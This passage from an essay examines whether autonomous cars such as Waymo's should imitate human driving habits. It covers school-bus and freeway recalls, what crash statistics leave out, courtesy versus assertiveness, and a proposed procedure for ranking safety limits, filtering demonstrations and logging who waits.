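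On November 9, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The company says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

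Waymo's cars have had more trouble on freeways. In June 2026, Waymo recalled its software because cars could enter construction zones at speed. One reason it gave in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The cars began returning to freeways on June 25, according to NHTSA (2026). On November 5, three of them drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the company must show its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before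 they can return. On November 20, Waymo issued another recall, covering closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic by hand.

None of this proves that the more assertive style made the cars break rules. According to the bus filing, the cause was a change in prediction, and a car can enter a work zone because it fails to recognize one. But in both the bus filing and the June filing, part of the fault was that the software prioritized a reasonable aim over a more important one.

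### What the crash figures leave out

Waymo's crash record is very good. Waymo (2026) reports 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Crashes with serious injuries were down 95%, and injury crashes involving pedestrians were down 93%. Independent researchers found a smaller advantage. IIHS, an insurance industry institute, estimates in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, and 35% fewer in San Francisco.

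The institute's data ends in 2024, before the reported change in driving style. Waymo's figures include the period after the change, but they combine all years, so they can't show whether it made the cars safer or less safe.

Crash rates would not measure courtesy even if they were split by date. Waymo's figures imply about 185 injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles. If a car made somebody brake hard once every 10 miles, it would cause about 150,000 hard-braking incidents for each injury crash. That number could double without visibly changing the crash rate if other people kept braking in time. The 12 school-bus citations also involved no collisions, so they don't appear in the injury statistics.

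Journalists have found problems of this kind by asking people. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, though serious crashes were rare.

### Reasons to copy people

People rely on each other's habits. A driver approaching an intersection starts to react before the other car moves, based on what drivers there usually do. According to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, Waymo has used this argument for assertive driving, which it says helps its cars blend in and be more predictable.

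But people can learn to predict a driver who is unlike them, as long as that driver is consistent. A Waymo is easy to recognize, and a car that always stops fully at stop signs soon becomes predictable to anyone who meets it often. The pedestrian who told the Journal about the accelerating Waymo was startled because he was used to the old style. So a builder who suddenly changes how its fleet drives loses some of the predictability that copying people was supposed to provide.

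Rear-end collisions could in principle show how much predictability matters. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* counts 78 serious crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 of those, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or a traffic light. Some of the drivers behind may have expected it to keep rolling, but people also run into human drivers who have stopped. To find out whether Waymos' stops surprise drivers more, someone would have to compare how often Waymos and human-driven cars are hit from behind per full stop.

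Smoother traffic is another reason to copy people, and the one Ludwick emphasized. If a car hesitates for ten seconds with six people waiting behind it, they lose a minute in total. But a car that pushes ahead can save those people time by delaying a pedestrian or a driver in front, so whether traffic has become smoother depends on whose delay the builder counts.

The best argument for human data may be that it includes customs nobody thinks to write down. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that driving is social behavior as well as a set of rules, and gives the example of a police maneuver on November 6. It was a "traffic break", in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all lanes to hold everyone back. Hogan did not know the term when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car.

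Recordings would contain few traffic breaks, so a cloned policy might not learn how to respond to them either. Hogan could rely on his general understanding of what police officers want, which is much harder to learn from trajectories than the size of a normal gap. Imitation is most useful for customs that people follow many times a day.

### Reasons not to

Human drivers speed and roll through stop signs, and a policy that imitates them well will do the same. The builder can forbid speeding and still copy other habits, because speed limits are easy to state. Some rules are harder to impose because they need exceptions. For example, a driver may have to cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck.

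A stronger reply is that a rolling stop is sometimes harmless. A car with sensors on every side may judge better than a person whether an intersection is empty, and a full stop at an empty intersection achieves little. One San Franciscan told the Journal that she makes rolling stops herself when it is safe, but she did not entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk. Her caution seems right, because a cloned policy learns how people move through an empty intersection but may not learn how they check that it is empty. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers* makes a related point about Tesla's driver-assistance software, which began to drive through crosswalks when it calculated that it could pass a pedestrian in time. Obeying the law is an imperfect measure of safe driving but good enough to use, according to the post.

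Customs that favor the pushy are harder to deal with because they may break no rule. Suppose drivers on some street let others merge only when forced to. The recordings will contain many forced merges and few in which a driver waited and was given a gap. A policy trained on them will learn to force its way in and to ignore anyone who waits politely. People who hesitate, perhaps because they are old, new to the city or traveling with children, will wait longest.

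One argument for copying even these customs is that a single polite car among pushy ones can create danger. If it stops for a pedestrian on a road with two lanes in each direction, the pedestrian may step out in front of a driver in the next lane who does not stop. In the Austin case, one car passed the stopped Waymo in the lane beside it, and three others drove between the Waymo and the bus. This danger is a good reason to yield early and visibly, and with care on wide roads, but a weaker reason to give up yielding.

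Another weakness of the defense is that a fleet can influence customs far more than one driver can. One courteous driver hardly changes what others on the street expect, but a single software update changed 3,067 Waymos. If thousands of cars let people merge, drivers who wait politely start to get a turn, but if the cars all push in, they strengthen the custom that their builder only meant to copy.

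### Whether a person is the right model for a robot

A robot that perfectly copied a considerate person could still behave badly, because people may not treat it as a person. In *Learning Strategies for Successful Crowd Navigation*, Daulatabad and Nath (2024) question whether a person moving among other people is an adequate stand-in for a robot. For example, a person might tap someone on the shoulder to get past, but it is unclear whether people would do that to a robot, or how they would react if a robot did it to them.

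Reports describe opposite reactions to Waymo's cars. During five rides in June 2023, a reporter for Tech Brew (2023) saw pedestrians and drivers keep well away from the cars, apparently because they were unsure whether the cars would slow down. A woman in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* goes first at stop signs when it isn't her turn because she knows the Waymo will stop. Other drivers in the same article think the cars have become more aggressive.

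These anecdotes show that people sometimes fear a driverless car and sometimes take advantage of it, but not how often they do either. Most of the pedestrian studies described earlier cannot show this. Tsai and Oh's participants, for example, compared two robot controllers, not a robot and a person.

Habits that a robot learned from recordings of people may have different effects if people fear the robot or expect it to always give way. Suppose that when a pedestrian and a human driver reach a crossing at the same time, the pedestrian steps back in 2 of 10 encounters and the driver then goes. If nervous pedestrians step back from a driverless car in 6 of 10, a car that copies the driver will go first three times as often. It follows the same rule as the driver but benefits from the pedestrians' fear. If pedestrians instead learn that the car always gives way, a car that copies a patient driver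 may wait much longer than the driver ever had to.

A builder can test whether people behave differently toward a car that appears to have no driver. The same car drives the same route many times, sometimes with its driver in plain view and sometimes with the driver hidden, while cameras record who yields and how much room people leave. The driver should not know which pedestrians to expect, and should follow fixed instructions about when to go. If people's behavior does differ, recordings of human drivers need correcting before a robot uses them. The builder should repeat the test after a year, since people may become less nervous, or bolder, as they get used to the cars.

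Another approach is to collect demonstrations with the robot itself. Daulatabad and Nath had several people steer a small wheeled robot through a university hallway by joystick before, during and after classes. The recordings therefore included how people reacted to a robot, and using several operators kept any one person's habits from dominating. They also proposed asking pedestrians whether the robot disrupted them more than a person would. Most of their training data came from two hours in one hallway on one day, so it covered few situations, but the same method would work on a larger scale.

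Unlike a car with a human driver, a robot car can also travel empty, and then waiting delays nobody on board. For this reason, Sun and colleagues suggested giving courtesy more weight in a car without passengers. The Waymo that passed the Austin bus was empty, so leaving early saved no passenger any time.

Still, an empty car that waits in a traffic lane holds up everyone behind it, which is the problem Waymo says it was trying to fix. Sometimes the considerate choice is one that a person in a hurry would rarely make, such as pulling over to let the queue past and then waiting.

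### A procedure for choosing

The builder lists the legal and safety requirements that no courtesy may override, then states which requirement takes priority when two conflict. The bus recall shows why the order has to be explicit. Keeping out of a bus's way and staying stopped for its flashing lights are both sensible rules, and testing either one alone could have missed the fault. Every courtesy rule therefore needs test scenes in which it conflicts with each limit. Exceptions, such as crossing a double line to pass a stopped truck, need written conditions and ideally the regulator's agreement. The limits should also apply to advice from remote staff. For example, a car that has stopped for a school bus could require a second confirmation before it moves.

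Copying a random sample of drivers means copying local customs, including the bad ones. Professional drivers may be safer but more cautious than other drivers expect. The builder should choose between them based on whether matching local customs or safety matters more for the robot, and should record where and when the demonstrations took place. For a pavement robot, operators who steer the actual machine are usually a better source than pedestrians.

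**A filter for bad habits should keep difficult situations in the data.** Deleting every merge that left too little room would remove more examples from dense traffic, where people make hasty merges more often, as Mattas and colleagues found in Germany. Suppose that 10 of 100 merges in light traffic and 80 of 100 in heavy traffic fail the test. Deleting them leaves 90 examples from light traffic and only 20 from heavy traffic, so the policy may become too cautious in heavy traffic, where it needs to negotiate. A better filter groups the merges by traffic density, then keeps the most considerate half at each level, excluding any that break the safety limits.

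A learner can sometimes improve on flawed demonstrations, as the anchored cars did, but the reward corrects only what it measures. A rolling stop that causes no crash will survive unless the builder filters it out or penalizes it. Applied to habits discussed in this section, the procedure might give these decisions:

| Human habit | Copy it? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling through a stop sign when nobody seems to be there | No | It is illegal, and the car may have missed someone |
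| Crossing a double line to pass a stopped truck | Sometimes | The oncoming lane must be visibly clear for the whole maneuver |
| Moving before a pedestrian has left the crosswalk | No | It saves a second or two and can frighten the pedestrian |
| Going promptly when it is one's turn at a four-way stop | Yes | Hesitation leaves others unsure who should go |
| Forcing a way into dense traffic | No | The car should signal early and accept a gap that needs only gentle braking |
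| Staying behind a police car that weaves across the lanes | Yes | The builder should also add it to the written limits, because recordings contain few examples |

When two people want the same space and one has to wait, the builder should log who waited, for how long, who had priority and whether the robot carried a passenger. The log should also include people held up behind the robot.

Each decision can look reasonable even when one group does most of the waiting. Suppose that an empty taxi meets a waiting pedestrian 1,000 times in a month, on streets where neither has clear priority and no other cars are around. The pedestrian waits in 900 cases, for 6 seconds on average, and the taxi waits in 100 cases, for 3 seconds. An engineer reviewing any one of these encounters might approve it because six seconds is a short wait. Over the month, though, pedestrians have waited a total of an hour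 and a half, compared with five minutes for the taxi. The builder can raise the weight on courtesy for empty cars and check the next month's log to see whether pedestrians wait less and whether drivers behind the taxi wait longer.
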